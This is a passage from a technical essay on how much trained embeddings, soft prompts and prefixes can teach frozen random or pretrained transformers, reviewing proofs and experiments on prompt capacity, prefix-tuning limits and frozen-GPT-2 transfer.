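Liu and colleagues prove another version of the theorem, in which every layer of the random network has the same weights. This network can still imitate targets whose layers all differ, so the embedding also supplies the differences between layers.

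The embedding can't produce the target's behavior without the frozen layers, which compare tokens, move information between positions and combine the results. But any target in the class can use these general operations, including two targets that give opposite answers to the same question. The existence of an embedding that produces an ability therefore doesn't show that the network already had that ability.

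Liu and colleagues suggest that much of a transformer's expressive power may lie in its input representation rather than its learned weights. This is a fair reading for the small networks that the theorem covers. Applying it to large pretrained models would be a mistake, since the theorem gives no guarantee at their size and the proof needs large embeddings to encode a whole network.

The same problem arises in research on how trained networks work. Researchers often test whether a network implements an algorithm by looking for a map between the algorithm's variables and the network's internal activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, such a map exists for any algorithm and any network if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. In its experiments, learned maps matched algorithms almost perfectly to networks with random weights, and the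 match held on new data. It recommends restricting the maps to linear ones where there is reason to, or otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity.

The same trade-off applies to embeddings and prompts. When an input contains as many numbers as the network it imitates, the imitation is weak evidence that the frozen weights contributed anything specific to the task. The evidence is stronger when a very short input produces a behavior that would take far more information to specify from scratch, because the rest of that information must have come from the frozen weights.

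## A proof that a soft prompt can store a function for a random transformer to read out

A soft prompt can hold a list of worked examples, which is simpler than encoding a whole second network, as the trained input had to do in the proof about embeddings. Hsu and Lai proved that with such a prompt, a random transformer with one attention layer can approximate any reasonably smooth function, even with every weight frozen. Their prompt comes from a formula instead of training, which makes it clear exactly what the prompt and the network each contribute.

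### Predicting from nearby examples

The proof makes the transformer carry out kernel regression, a statistical method from the 1960s. It predicts the answer for a new input by averaging known answers, with the most weight on the examples closest to that input. For examples $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the prediction at $x$ is

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{\sum_i e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2/2h^2}\; y_i}{\sum_i e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2/2h^2}},$$

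where the bandwidth $h$ sets how quickly an example loses weight with distance.

Suppose there are three examples on a line, at 0, 1 and 2, with answers 3, 5 and 10, and the bandwidth is 0.5. For the input 1.2, the three weights are 0.056, 0.923 and 0.278. Dividing by their sum turns them into shares of 4.5, 73.4 and 22.1 percent, and the prediction is

$$0.045 \times 3 + 0.734 \times 5 + 0.221 \times 10 \approx 6.0.$$

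Softmax attention over a set of prompt vectors $p_1, \dots, p_n$ has nearly the same form. It averages their values $v(p_i)$ using exponentiated scores $s(x, p_i)$ as weights:

$$\frac{\sum_i e^{s(x,p_i)}\, v(p_i)}{\sum_i e^{s(x,p_i)}}.$$

The difference is that kernel regression uses a squared distance, while an attention score is a dot product. Expanding the square removes this obstacle:

$$-\frac{\|x-x_i\|^2}{2h^2} = -\frac{\|x\|^2}{2h^2} + \frac{x\cdot x_i}{h^2} - \frac{\|x_i\|^2}{2h^2}.$$

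The first term on the right is the same for every example, so it cancels out of the fraction. The other two terms are linear in $x$, as a dot product requires. In the numerical example, they give scores of 0, 2.8 and 1.6, which lead to the same three shares as before.

### Writing an example into a vector

In Hsu and Lai's basic network, the embedding of an input consists of its coordinates, then a 1, then zeros. Only some of the frozen weights then affect the result. Let $A$ be the block of the combined query-key matrix that multiplies the input's coordinates, $b$ the row that multiplies the 1, and $w$ the column of the value matrix that the output uses. For a prompt vector $p$, the score and value are

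$$s(x,p) = x\cdot(Ap) + b\cdot p, \qquad v(p) = w\cdot p.$$

To store example $i$, the prompt vector $p_i$ must therefore satisfy

$$A p_i = \frac{x_i}{h^2}, \qquad b\cdot p_i = -\frac{\|x_i\|^2}{2h^2} + \beta, \qquad w\cdot p_i = y_i.$$

The first two equations encode the example's position and the third encodes its answer. The constant $\beta$ deals with a complication explained below. For the three examples on the line, the equations are:

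| Example | $Ap$ | $b\cdot p$ | $w\cdot p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 0, answer 3 | 0 | $\beta$ | 3 |
| Position 1, answer 5 | 4 | $\beta - 2$ | 5 |
| Position 2, answer 10 | 8 | $\beta - 8$ | 10 |

Each vector has to meet only three conditions but has 256 free entries in a network of width 256. Many solutions therefore exist, and Hsu and Lai take the shortest one.

A solution exists for every possible example if the rows of $A$, together with $b$ and $w$, are linearly independent. Normally distributed random weights meet this rank condition with probability 1. The rows of $A$ and $b$ are rows of the random query matrix multiplied by the random key matrix. With probability 1, the query rows are independent and the key matrix is invertible, so the multiplied rows are also independent. The vector $w$ comes from the separate value matrix, so with probability 1 it lies outside the subspace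 that the other rows span, which has zero volume. The network needs to be only two entries wider than its input, whereas the width in the embedding proof grows exponentially with depth. The construction also works if the embedding and the output map are random, because this changes only the coefficients in the equations.

The input also attends to itself, which adds an unwanted term to the average. The prompt cannot change this term but can make it negligible. Adding $\beta$ to every prompt score multiplies all the prompt's weights by $e^\beta$ and leaves their proportions unchanged. In the example, the exponentiated scores sum to 22.4 when $\beta = 0$. If the input's score with itself were 3, its weight would be 20.1, and it would take 47 percent of the attention. With $\beta = 8$, it would take 0.03 percent.

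### The number and size of the vectors

The accuracy depends on how smooth the function is and how many directions the inputs vary in. Hsu and Lai measure smoothness by an exponent $a$ between 0 and 1, for which

$$|f(x)-f(x')| \le C\,\|x-x'\|^a$$

with some constant $C$. The intrinsic dimension $D$ can be much lower than the number of coordinates. Points on the surface of a sphere, for instance, have three coordinates but $D = 2$. If the prompt stores $n$ randomly drawn examples with noisy answers, the average squared error falls as

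$$n^{-2a/(2a+D)},$$

up to logarithmic factors. This rate comes from a compromise over the bandwidth. A wide bandwidth blurs the function and adds a squared error of about $h^{2a}$. A narrow one leaves few examples over which to average out the noise, and adds about $1/(nh^D)$. Setting $h = n^{-1/(2a+D)}$ makes the two equal.

For $a = 1$, reducing the squared error tenfold takes $10^{(2+D)/2}$ times as many prompt vectors, which is about 32 times as many when $D = 1$, 100 times when $D = 2$, and a million times when $D = 10$. The logarithmic factors weaken the guarantee further in high dimensions. For $D = 10$, the bound includes a factor of $(\log n)^{16}$, so it does not start to fall until $n$ is above $10^{41}$.

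Up to logarithmic factors, no method can learn such functions from $n$ noisy examples at a faster rate, so attention is not the cause of the slow rate. But a prompt need not use one vector per example, and Hsu and Lai leave open whether fewer vectors could work as well.

The vectors must also become longer as the bandwidth narrows, because the equations contain $1/h^2$. For $a = 1$, the bound on their length grows as $n^{2/(2+D)}$, the same rate at which the error falls. Reducing the error tenfold therefore raises the bound about tenfold, whatever the dimension. Widening the network at first reduces the length needed. But if the embedding and output map are also random, the input's attention to itself grows with width, which requires a larger $\beta$ and eventually longer vectors.

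These figures assume random weights with a standard deviation of 1. With GPT-2's 0.02, the main term of the bound would be 2,500 times as large, because each score multiplies two small weights. Most real transformers would also rescale such long vectors with layer normalization, which the proof leaves out.

### Constructed prompts and trained prompts

Hsu and Lai tested the construction on a smooth, wavy function on a sphere, using networks of width 256 and adding noise between −1 and 1 to the function's values. The constructed prompts performed almost identically to ordinary kernel regression, and their squared error fell at about the predicted rate of $n^{-1/2}$.

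Hsu and Lai also trained prompts by gradient descent on frozen networks. With the simple fixed embedding, the trained prompts improved slightly faster with length than the constructed ones, so the formula is probably not the most efficient way to use the vectors. When the embedding and output map were also random, training produced nothing useful, although the constructed prompts still worked. Hsu and Lai attribute this to the large frozen weights, which made the attention scores too extreme for gradient descent to handle. Training also failed to find suitable vectors in Liu and colleagues' attention-only networks, although such vectors existed.

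Without a prompt, even training the weights did not help, because attention over a single vector outputs a linear function of that vector, which cannot fit a wavy surface. In the network with the fixed embedding, adding random prompt vectors and training the weights worked about as well as training the prompt. The network therefore needs extra vectors to attend to, but either the vectors or the weights can store the information about the function.

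### A clear case of taught ability

This is a clear case of taught ability because, as with the embedding in the earlier proof, everything specific to the function is in the trained input. Someone who knew the frozen weights could read it back out. Multiplying the third vector by $A$ gives 8, which corresponds to position 2, and multiplying it by $w$ gives the answer 10. Replacing that 10 with −10 would change the function near 2 without changing any weight. The network compares the input with the stored positions and averages the stored answers in the same way for every function.

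The proof also shows how a lookup table can pass a held-out test. The prompted network gives good answers for inputs that are not among its examples, because nearby inputs have similar answers. On a smooth task, the network can therefore succeed on new inputs even if the prompt supplied the whole solution. Modular addition is harder to solve this way, because the numbers' random vectors do not reflect their order and averaging over nearby examples would not give the right sum. An evaluator could check for lookup by testing whether the closest training examples predict the held-out answers.

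### Inputs with more than one token

The theorem covers inputs that fit into a single vector, and this restriction matters a great deal in a one-layer network. Suppose two longer inputs end in the same token, and the network produces its answer at that token. What the prompt adds to the attention there depends only on the prompt and the final token. Let $N$ be the prompt's weighted sum of values and $Z$ the sum of its weights. If $N_1, Z_1$ and $N_2, Z_2$ are the same sums over the tokens of the two inputs, the outputs of a single attention head are

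$$\frac{N+N_1}{Z+Z_1} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{N+N_2}{Z+Z_2}.$$

If the output is a single number, even a prompt of a million vectors can adjust only two numbers, $N$ and $Z$, for all the inputs that share a final token. In modular addition, 199 different sums share each final token, so a one-layer network of this kind could not look up their answers in its prompt.

*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proved, under several assumptions about the weights, that for some pairs of input-output examples, no prompt can make a one-layer transformer reproduce both. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025) removed most of these assumptions, allowed several heads, and found that such a transformer cannot memorize most pairs of examples whose inputs share a token, however long the prompt is. The same separation between prompt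 and input also limits how far a prefix can change attention patterns.

Deeper networks are less restricted, since a lower layer can mix the prompt into the input's own vectors before a higher layer compares them. But Hsu and Lai did not extend their proof to deeper networks, multiple attention heads, feed-forward layers or residual connections. They caution that it is not obvious that extra components would only help when the weights are random.

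### How much a prompt can store

For transformers of any depth, Meyer and colleagues proved that the number of input-output pairs a prompt can teach grows at most in proportion to its length. The proof counts prompts and answers. Let $L$ be the largest change in the output per unit of change in the input, $r$ the maximum length of a vector, and $\varepsilon$ the error allowed in each answer. Prompts that differ very little produce nearly the same outputs, so for a prompt of $m_p$ vectors of width $d$, at most about

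$$\left(\frac{3Lr}{\varepsilon}\right)^{d\,m_p}$$

prompts differ in any way that matters. If there are $k$ answers of $m$ vectors each, there are at least $(r/3\varepsilon)^{dmk}$ distinguishable sets of answers. Most sets have no prompt that produces them once

$$mk > m_p\,\frac{\log(3Lr/\varepsilon)}{\log(r/3\varepsilon)}.$$

For example, if $L = 100$, $r = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the fraction is about 2.9. For most sets of more than 59 one-vector answers, no prompt of 20 vectors can then produce the whole set. Raising $L$ to a million only raises the limit from 59 to 111, because $L$ appears inside a logarithm. A prompt could store more answers if each were a single number instead of a full vector. The kernel construction stays far below this limit. On the sphere, it uses a vector of 256 entries to meet five conditions.

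Meyer and colleagues also proved that if a prompt's vectors have bounded norm, the number of pairs it can store has a limit that does not depend on the prompt's length. This does not contradict the kernel construction, in which the norms grow with the number of examples. The limit seems far too high to explain why language models perform worse with long contexts, although they present it as an explanation. For a width of 768, with $L = 100$ and $r = 1$, their formula gives more than $10^{1700}$ pairs.

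*Prompt Tuning Transformers for Data Memorization* proves that a transformer of constant size can memorize $n$ input-output pairs, with sequences of length $N$, using only about $\sqrt{nN}$ prompt vectors, so quadrupling the number of pairs only doubles the prompt length. This does not contradict the linear limit, because the settings differ in two ways. The transformer here can generate several tokens, and generating more of them can make up for a shorter prompt. The numbers in the prompt must also become more precise as $n$ grows, which the linear limit's fixed error tolerance rules out. The extra precision is necessary because $n$ arbitrary answers contain at least on the order of $n$ bits and the prompt has far fewer than $n$ vectors of fixed width. In the paper's experiments on random transformers, shorter prompts were enough when the data had low-rank structure, meaning it varied in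 only a few directions.

Measurements on pretrained models give a better idea of practical capacity. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a single input vector to make a frozen model reproduce one particular text. With Llama-3.1-8B, which has width 4,096, one vector could encode 1,568 tokens from a book or 792 tokens of randomly chosen words. The random words are another clear case of taught content, since pretraining could not have supplied their order. The vector reduced the information needed to specify them by about 4,500 bits, or 1.1 bits per entry in the vector. At that rate, 20 vectors of width 1,024 would hold about 2,500 nine-bit answers, compared with the 925 estimated from the capacity of trained embeddings. Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, 16 vectors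 stored 7,168 tokens, 14 times as many as one vector.

Kuratov and colleagues counted a text as stored if the model predicted at least 99 percent of its tokens when given the correct preceding ones. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found that the remaining errors often fell on the first two tokens, so the model went wrong immediately when it generated the text by itself. They lengthened the text one token at a time and required perfect reproduction at every step. By this stricter standard, one vector still stored 1,438 tokens on average in Llama-3.1-8B.

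The stored text was of little use for other tasks. Placing the vector before multiple-choice questions lowered the model's accuracy, even when the original text was also present. How much a vector could store also depended on the frozen network. When Tarasov and colleagues cut pretrained models down to their first few layers and briefly retrained them to repair the cut, capacity increased with the number of layers kept and the model's width.

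## What prefix-tuning could and could not add to small pretrained transformers

In both universality proofs, the trained input contained everything specific to the task. Petrov and colleagues provide the best evidence that trained inputs usually work differently in pretrained models. They trained small transformers on a few simple tasks, so they knew which skills each model had learned, and then prefix-tuned them. The prefixes brought out and combined those skills, but mostly failed on tasks that needed others. If this held for all pretrained models, an evaluator who raised a model's score with a prefix could infer that the model already had the ability.

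### How a prefix changes attention

Consider one attention head and a prefix of one vector, with key $k_0$ and value $b$. The attention that position $i$ pays to a content token $j$, meaning a token of the actual input, becomes

$$A'_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{k})}{\exp(q_i\cdot k_0/\sqrt{k}) + \sum_r \exp(q_i\cdot k_r/\sqrt{k})} = (1-\alpha_i)\,A_{ij},$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the share of attention that goes to the prefix. The prefix adds a term to the denominator but leaves the numerator alone, so it scales down the attention to every content token by the same factor. If a position gives three tokens 60, 30 and 10 percent of its attention and the prefix takes half, the tokens get 30, 15 and 5 percent. Their ratios stay the same.

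The head's output at position $i$ then becomes

$$t'_i = \alpha_i\, b + (1-\alpha_i)\, t_i,$$

where $t_i$ is the output without the prefix. The prefix therefore mixes a bias into the output. The direction of the bias is fixed, and the content affects only how much of it is mixed in. With several prefix vectors, $b$ is a weighted average of their values, and the weights can vary with the query. Petrov and colleagues found little such variation in the first layer of GPT-2 with a prefix of ten vectors, though some later layers varied more.

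The formula applies to each head separately, so a prefix can take nearly all the attention in one head and very little in another. This lets it select among the attention patterns a layer's heads already have, but it can't give any head a new pattern.

The formula also assumes that the content vectors entering the layer are unchanged, which is guaranteed only in the first layer. The second layer receives the modified outputs $t'_i$. Petrov and colleagues work out the effect for two attention layers with nothing between them. Let $H$ be the second layer's combined query-key matrix, and suppose every position gives the prefix the same share $\alpha$. After dropping terms that are the same for every $j$, which the softmax cancels, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ is

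$$(1-\alpha)^2\; t_i^\top H\, t_j \;+\; \alpha(1-\alpha)\; b^\top H\, t_j.$$

The first term is a weaker version of the matching that the model already does. The second gives all positions the same extra preference for certain tokens. For example, a prefix in the first layer could make every position in the second layer favor large digits. It could not add a rule such as "attend to tokens equal to this one", because that rule makes the preferred token depend on $i$ in a new way. Full fine-tuning can add such a rule by changing $H$.

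Feed-forward layers loosen this restriction because they are nonlinear. A bias can switch some of their neurons on or off and change which features of the content reach the next layer. Petrov and colleagues argue, without proving it, that prefixes remain limited in deep networks because the frozen layers still do all the mixing between content tokens.

### Sorting, adding and counting

The table summarizes the main experiments. The four pretraining tasks were sorting digits in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to each digit, and adding two to each digit. The rank of a LoRA update sets its size.

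| Pretrained model | New target | Prefix vectors per layer | Accuracy with prefix | Accuracy with weight training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, ascending sort | Descending sort | 1 | 0% | 85% (all weights) |
| 1 layer, four tasks | Any one of the four | 1 | 90–98% | High, no figure given |
| 40 layers, four tasks | Ascending sort, then add one | 12 | 93% | Not reported |
| 40 layers, four tasks | Counting | 12 | 1% | Not reported |
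| 4 layers, four tasks | Counting | 12 | 0% | 92% (rank-1 LoRA) |
| 4 layers, English to German | English to Spanish | 66 | 0.18% | 94.8% (rank-4 LoRA) |

In the first experiment, a model with one attention head learned to sort ten digits between 0 and 7 in ascending order, and it got 91 percent of the sequences entirely right. It attended to the smallest digits first. Full fine-tuning reversed this pattern, and the model learned to sort in descending order. With a prefix, the model still attended to the smallest digits, and it got 0 percent of the sequences right in descending order. The prefix did change the output, since accuracy on ascending order also fell to zero. A single wrong digit counted as a failure, so the score on descending order could hide partial progress. The prefix was only one vector long, but by the formula a longer one would not have changed the attention among the digits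 either.

In the second experiment, the model was pretrained on all four tasks with nothing to indicate which one applied, so without a prefix it got each task right about a quarter of the time. A single prefix vector was enough to make it do any one of them reliably. This is a clear case of latent ability, because pretraining had covered all four tasks and the prefix only had to select one, which takes two bits of information.

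Petrov and colleagues suggest that the attention layer solves all four tasks in parallel, and that the bias determines which solution the feed-forward layer uses. As evidence, they show that the attention layer's outputs form a separate cluster for each prefix. But the clusters alone are weak evidence, since adding a different constant to the outputs for each prefix would also separate them. The model's four heads had also specialized, with one attending first to small digits and another to large ones, so the prefix may have worked partly by suppressing heads that were not useful for the task.

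The model had learned to sort and to add one in pretraining, but not to do one after the other. With a prefix, it did both in sequence with 93 percent accuracy. In another experiment, prefixes taught models to add two or three when pretraining had included only adding one, so there is no sharp line between combining old skills and learning a new one.

### Why counting failed

In the counting task, the model replaces each digit with the number of times it occurs, so 3 0 0 1 becomes 1 2 2 1. Even a transformer with two layers and two heads can do this exactly, but prefixes of 10, 50 and 100 vectors all failed to teach it to models with 4, 16 and 32 layers.

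Petrov and colleagues take the success of rank-1 LoRA as a sign that the prefix did not fail for lack of trained parameters, because both methods trained exactly the same number. But they applied LoRA only to the feed-forward layers, so the model learned to count with its query and key matrices frozen. Its attention patterns could change in later layers only because the updated feed-forward layers changed the inputs to those layers. A prefix also changes the vectors that reach later layers, so the fixed attention ratios within a layer do not fully explain why it failed. Perhaps no prefix can change those vectors in the right way, or perhaps gradient descent did not find one that can.

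In a related task, the first digit is a number $N$, and the model must replace every digit that occurs fewer than $N$ times with a zero. With prefixes of 100 vectors, models with 16 and 32 layers scored about 50 percent. This surprised Petrov and colleagues, who suggest that combining known skills may not be the whole explanation. However, the models may have reached this score without counting. If each of the ten digits is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 7, as in the sorting task, a model that always outputs ten zeros would score about 51 percent, because most digits occur only once or twice.

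A prefix's failure to bring out a skill is also unreliable evidence that the model lacks it, although Petrov and colleagues propose using such failures that way. In their experiments, a prefix of 50 vectors failed to bring out three of the four pretraining tasks that the 32-layer model had learned. They ran this experiment only once because of the resources it required, so it may have been an unlucky run, but it still shows that training a prefix can fail when the model has the ability.

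The translation experiment tested memorization. A four-layer model learned the German translations of 99.3 percent of 4,921 English words, and then had to learn the Spanish translations. With a prefix of 67,584 trained numbers, it got about nine words right, mostly ones spelled the same in both languages, such as "orbital". LoRA with 66,780 trained numbers reached 94.8 percent in half as many training steps. This result is compatible with the finding that a single trained vector can make a frozen model recite more than a thousand tokens, because a recited text is the same every time, whereas here the prefix had to produce a different answer for each input word.

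### Weights built to be prompted

The strongest counterexamples use weights designed for the purpose. Petrov and colleagues built a small transformer that a single soft-prompt vector can make carry out any mapping from one input token to one output token. With a vocabulary of four tokens, for instance, suppose the mapping sends 1 to 3, 2 to 1, 3 to 4, and 4 to 2. The prompt vector lists the answers divided by four:

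$$s = (0.75,\; 0.25,\; 1,\; 0.5).$$

If the input is token 2, attention adds 1 to the second entry, which gives (0.75, 1.25, 1, 0.5). The feed-forward part subtracts 1 from every entry and replaces negative results with zero. The only nonzero entry left is 0.25, which stands for token 1. There are $4^4 = 256$ such mappings, and each has its own vector. A prompt of one real token could select at most four of them. The attention pattern is the same for all 256, so the limit on attention ratios does not matter. The ability is entirely taught, because the prompt contains the whole answer table.

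Petrov and colleagues initially argued that real transformers do not behave like this. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) then proved in a second paper, *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, that a single attention head with suitable weights can approximate any continuous function when given the right prefix. For functions of whole sequences, the number of layers must grow in proportion to the sequence length. Petrov (2025) brings the two papers together in a doctoral thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation*, and recalls setting out to find a fundamental limit on prompting and eventually proving that idea wrong.

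The thesis also explains that the two results are compatible because the universal transformer relies on how the content tokens attend to the prompt, so it does not need new attention among the content tokens themselves. A prompt can store many points of a function, and the input attends most to the nearest ones, much as in the kernel construction of Hsu and Lai. For sequences, the proof uses the Kolmogorov-Arnold theorem, which states that any continuous function of several variables can be written using only sums and functions of one variable. The transformer can therefore combine the tokens by addition in a fixed way, while the prompt determines the one-variable functions.

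*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* reaches universality in almost the opposite way. It rounds all inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves a finite number of functions, and builds a transformer that stores all of them in its weights. If inputs and outputs are single numbers between 0 and 1, rounded down to one decimal place, there are already $10^{10}$ functions to store. The prompt only gives the number of the desired function, whereas in the lookup table it teaches the transformer the function. Success with a prompt therefore doesn't by itself show whether the function was already in the weights or was taught by the prompt.

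*Ask, and it shall be given* goes further, proving that some fixed, finite transformer can compute any computable function when given the right prompt. But Meyer and colleagues point out that such existence proofs rely on artificial weights and can require absurd resources. They calculate that one published construction would need a prompt of size greater than $10^{10^{640}}$ to memorize two input-output pairs at the width of BERT. Petrov leaves open whether ordinary pretraining produces a universal transformer.

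### Two examples that no prompt can fit

The universality proofs assume that the transformer's weights can be chosen. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* proved that for a one-layer transformer with fixed weights, no prompt can fit certain pairs of examples that share a final token. The bias formula gives a simple intuition for this limit.

At the shared token, the bias $b$ is the same for both inputs. Without the prompt, attention would output $t_1$ and $t_2$, but the correct answers require $y_1$ and $y_2$. The formula places each new output on the line between $b$ and the old one, so $b$ must lie on both the line through $t_1$ and $y_1$ and the line through $t_2$ and $y_2$. In three or more dimensions, two lines usually don't meet. When they don't, a longer prompt gives more choices of $b$, but none is on both lines.

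The paper confirmed this with a layer of width 10. Beyond a certain length, adding prompt vectors no longer reduced the error, while LoRA on the feed-forward part brought it below $10^{-10}$. Because that layer had random weights, the limit applies to random transformers too. When a prompt fails on a task, the cause is therefore not necessarily something missing from pretraining.

### Do prefixes change attention in large models?

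Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, accept the formula for a single layer but doubt that fixed attention patterns explain why prefix-tuning performs poorly on modern language models. They trained prefixes of 32 vectors on LLaMA2-7B-Chat, using one example per class. The prefix-tuned model identified the emotion in online comments 5.6 percent of the time, compared with 36.2 percent for LoRA. It scored 61.3 percent on sorting encyclopedia abstracts by topic, compared with 90.1 percent for LoRA.

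Wang and colleagues then examined the attention weights in the model's final layer. They left out the prefix positions and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one, which should recover the original pattern if the prefix had changed only the overall scale. In their heat maps, the resulting patterns looked clearly different from the originals. This is consistent with the analysis by Petrov and colleagues, which allows a prefix to change attention in later layers. But the heat maps cover only one example from each of two datasets, so they do not establish how large the change usually is or whether it helps.

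The second measurement is less direct. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the similarity between the 18th layer's representations with and without a prefix fell from 0.88 for a 16-vector prefix to 0.80 for a 64-vector one. Wang and colleagues treat this as a close approximation of the change in attention patterns, but a bias that passes through nonlinear layers can change the representations even if all the attention ratios stay the same.

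They attribute the poor performance to a trade-off that also follows from the bias formula. If the prefix is long compared with the input, $\alpha_i$ is large and the content's contribution $(1-\alpha_i)\,t_i$ is small, but if the input is long, the prefix has little influence. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for prompts made of real tokens. When the prompt is much longer than the task's text, the transformer is likely to give the same answer to all queries with the same length and last token. In a single layer, this happens when $\alpha_i$ is close to 1, since only $b$ remains.

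This trade-off is another reason a prefix might fail on something the model can do. LoRA's 36.2 percent came from only 28 training examples, so the model had probably already learned a good deal about the emotions. Wang and colleagues also report using the same low learning rate throughout, which may not have suited the prefixes.

### Why random transformers can still learn from trained inputs

Differences in what was trained and what the task required explain most of the apparent conflict between the results for random and pretrained transformers. Random transformers learn new tasks when only their inputs are trained, which pretrained ones seemingly could not do.

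| Experiment | Frozen network | What was trained or constructed | New matching among content tokens? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (Zhong and Andreas) | Random, 2 layers, width 1,024 | All embeddings and the unembedding | Yes | 100% |
| Random coins (Genewein and colleagues) | Random, 1 layer, width 128 | 6 prompt vectors | No | Near ideal for 50 flips |
| Smooth functions (Hsu and Lai) | Random, 1 layer, width 256 | One constructed vector per stored example | No, only one content token | As good as kernel regression |
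| Descending sort (Petrov and colleagues) | Pretrained, 1 layer | 1 prefix vector | Yes | 0% |
| Counting (Petrov and colleagues) | Pretrained, 4 layers | 12 prefix vectors per layer | Yes | 0% |

The most important difference is between training all the embeddings and training only a prefix. Embedding-only training can change the content tokens' vectors, which let random query and key matrices match markers in the retrieval task. In the first layer, a prefix cannot change those vectors or the matrices. Zhong and Andreas's success on retrieval therefore does not conflict with the failures on sorting and counting.

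The coin-flip experiment did use a soft prompt, but counting flips needs no new matching among content tokens. Attention spread evenly over the flips can average them, and the prompt can stand in for the two imaginary flips in Laplace's rule. With $h$ heads in $n$ flips, $\alpha = 2/(n+2)$ and a prompt value of one half, the bias formula gives

$$\frac{2}{n+2}\cdot\frac12 + \frac{n}{n+2}\cdot\frac{h}{n} = \frac{h+1}{n+2},$$

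which is exactly Laplace's rule. The limited change that a prefix can make is the one this task needs. In Hsu and Lai's proof, the input is a single token, so there are no attention ratios among content tokens to preserve.

Width and prefix length explain less. The translation model's prefix failed even though the model had a width of 256, twice that of the coin-flip network and the same as in Hsu and Lai's experiments. The coin-flip prompt had only six vectors, while prefixes of up to 100 vectors per layer did not teach counting. Extra vectors can store more examples, as in Hsu and Lai's construction, but they would not help a one-layer network match content tokens in a new way.

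On the two-coin mixture, a soft prompt brought the random network close to the ideal predictor within the tuned length, but the pretrained network fell short. This difference remains unexplained. The bias formula does not account for it, because the formula is the same for both networks and neither needs to match the flips to one another in a new way. Genewein and colleagues' Bayesian account explains why real flips cannot adapt the pretrained network to this task, but not why soft prompts, which no sequence of flips can reproduce, are nearly as limited. Pretraining may have arranged the network's internal states so that a bias can push them in only a few useful directions.

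The failure on counting in deeper networks is also unexplained, since no theorem rules out success there. Petrov and colleagues did not repeat their experiments on untrained copies of their models. If prefixes brought an untrained copy close to the 93 percent that the pretrained model reached on sorting and adding one, the pretrained model's result would no longer be evidence of combined skills. If an untrained copy scored well above zero on counting, that would suggest that pretraining had made the network harder to reprogram.

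## Frozen pretrained networks compared with frozen random ones

Other researchers have tested the untrained copies that Petrov and colleagues left out, giving pretrained and random networks the same light training. The pretrained network usually performs better, but changing the training settings can make its lead several times larger or smaller.

### A frozen language model on bits, images and proteins

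In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) froze the attention and feed-forward layers of GPT-2, which had learned only from text. They then adapted the model to other kinds of data by training a new linear input layer, a linear output layer, the positional embeddings, and the scale and shift in each layer normalization. For small color images, this came to 106,752 trainable parameters, or about 0.09 percent of the model. This method changes more than the input, because the normalization parameters can rescale every coordinate twice per layer inside the network.

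The comparison used seven tasks. In bit memory, the network sees five strings of 1,000 bits, then sees one of them again with about half its bits hidden, and must fill in the hidden bits. In XOR, it marks where two five-bit strings differ. In ListOps, it finds the value of a nested expression such as [MAX 4 3 [MIN 2 3] 1 0], which equals 4. Three tasks use images: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs of objects (CIFAR-10), and a harder version of CIFAR-10 that presents the photographs in grayscale, one pixel at a time. In the last task, the network assigns a protein to one of 1,195 structural classes.

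| Task | Frozen pretrained | Frozen random | Frozen random, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit memory | 100% | 75.8% | 100% |
| XOR | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ListOps | 38.4% | 34.3% | 37.4% |
| Digits | 98.0% | 91.7% | 97.2% |
| Photographs | 68.2% | 61.7% | 56.5% |
| Photographs, pixel by pixel | 38.6% | 36.1% | 33.1% |
| Proteins | 12.7% | 9.3% | 11.0% |

With ordinary random weights, the frozen network matches the pretrained one on XOR and scores slightly lower on pixel-by-pixel photographs (2.5 points), proteins (3.4) and ListOps (4.1), though the protein gap is more than a quarter of the pretrained score. The largest gap is on bit memory, where the random network scores about 75 percent. It could get that score by copying the visible bits and guessing the hidden ones, so it probably never learned to find the matching string.

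For the last column, Lu and colleagues drew new random weights with the same mean and standard deviation as the pretrained weights in each layer. This closed the gap with the pretrained network on bit memory and most of the gap on digits and ListOps, but lowered both photograph scores. They conclude that better initialization can't replace pretraining. That seems right for photographs, but on bit memory the original random network had failed mainly because its weights were badly scaled. The better of the two random networks on each task is within one point of the pretrained network on four of the seven tasks.

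The architecture also contributes a good deal. On ListOps, a frozen random LSTM scored 16.7 percent even after Lu and colleagues added residual connections and positional embeddings. The frozen random transformer scored 34.3 percent, and pretraining added only four points. Random transformers also improved with size, scoring 61.7 percent on photographs with 12 layers and 65.7 percent with 36. In networks where only the embeddings were trained, accuracy on addition had collapsed by eight layers, so the normalization parameters that Lu and colleagues also trained may help keep deep random networks usable.

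### How the learning rate changed the comparison

Lu and colleagues used a single learning rate, 0.001, for almost every task, and apparently ran each setting once. In *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the tasks with learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.01. They ran each setting three times and used separate validation data to choose the best rate for each network.

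They also fixed ListOps, where the original code had cut expressions of up to 2,000 tokens to 512 and dropped the closing brackets. Without them, [MIN 4 [MAX 2 3] 1] and [MIN 4 [MAX 2 3 1]] look identical, although the answers are 1 and 3.

| Task | Frozen random | Frozen pretrained | Gap | Original gap | All weights trained, random start | All weights trained, pretrained start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
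| ListOps | 38.9% | 46.1% | 7.2 | 4.1 | 57.6% | 56.3% |
| Digits | 98.0% | 98.5% | 0.5 | 6.3 | 98.7% | 99.0% |
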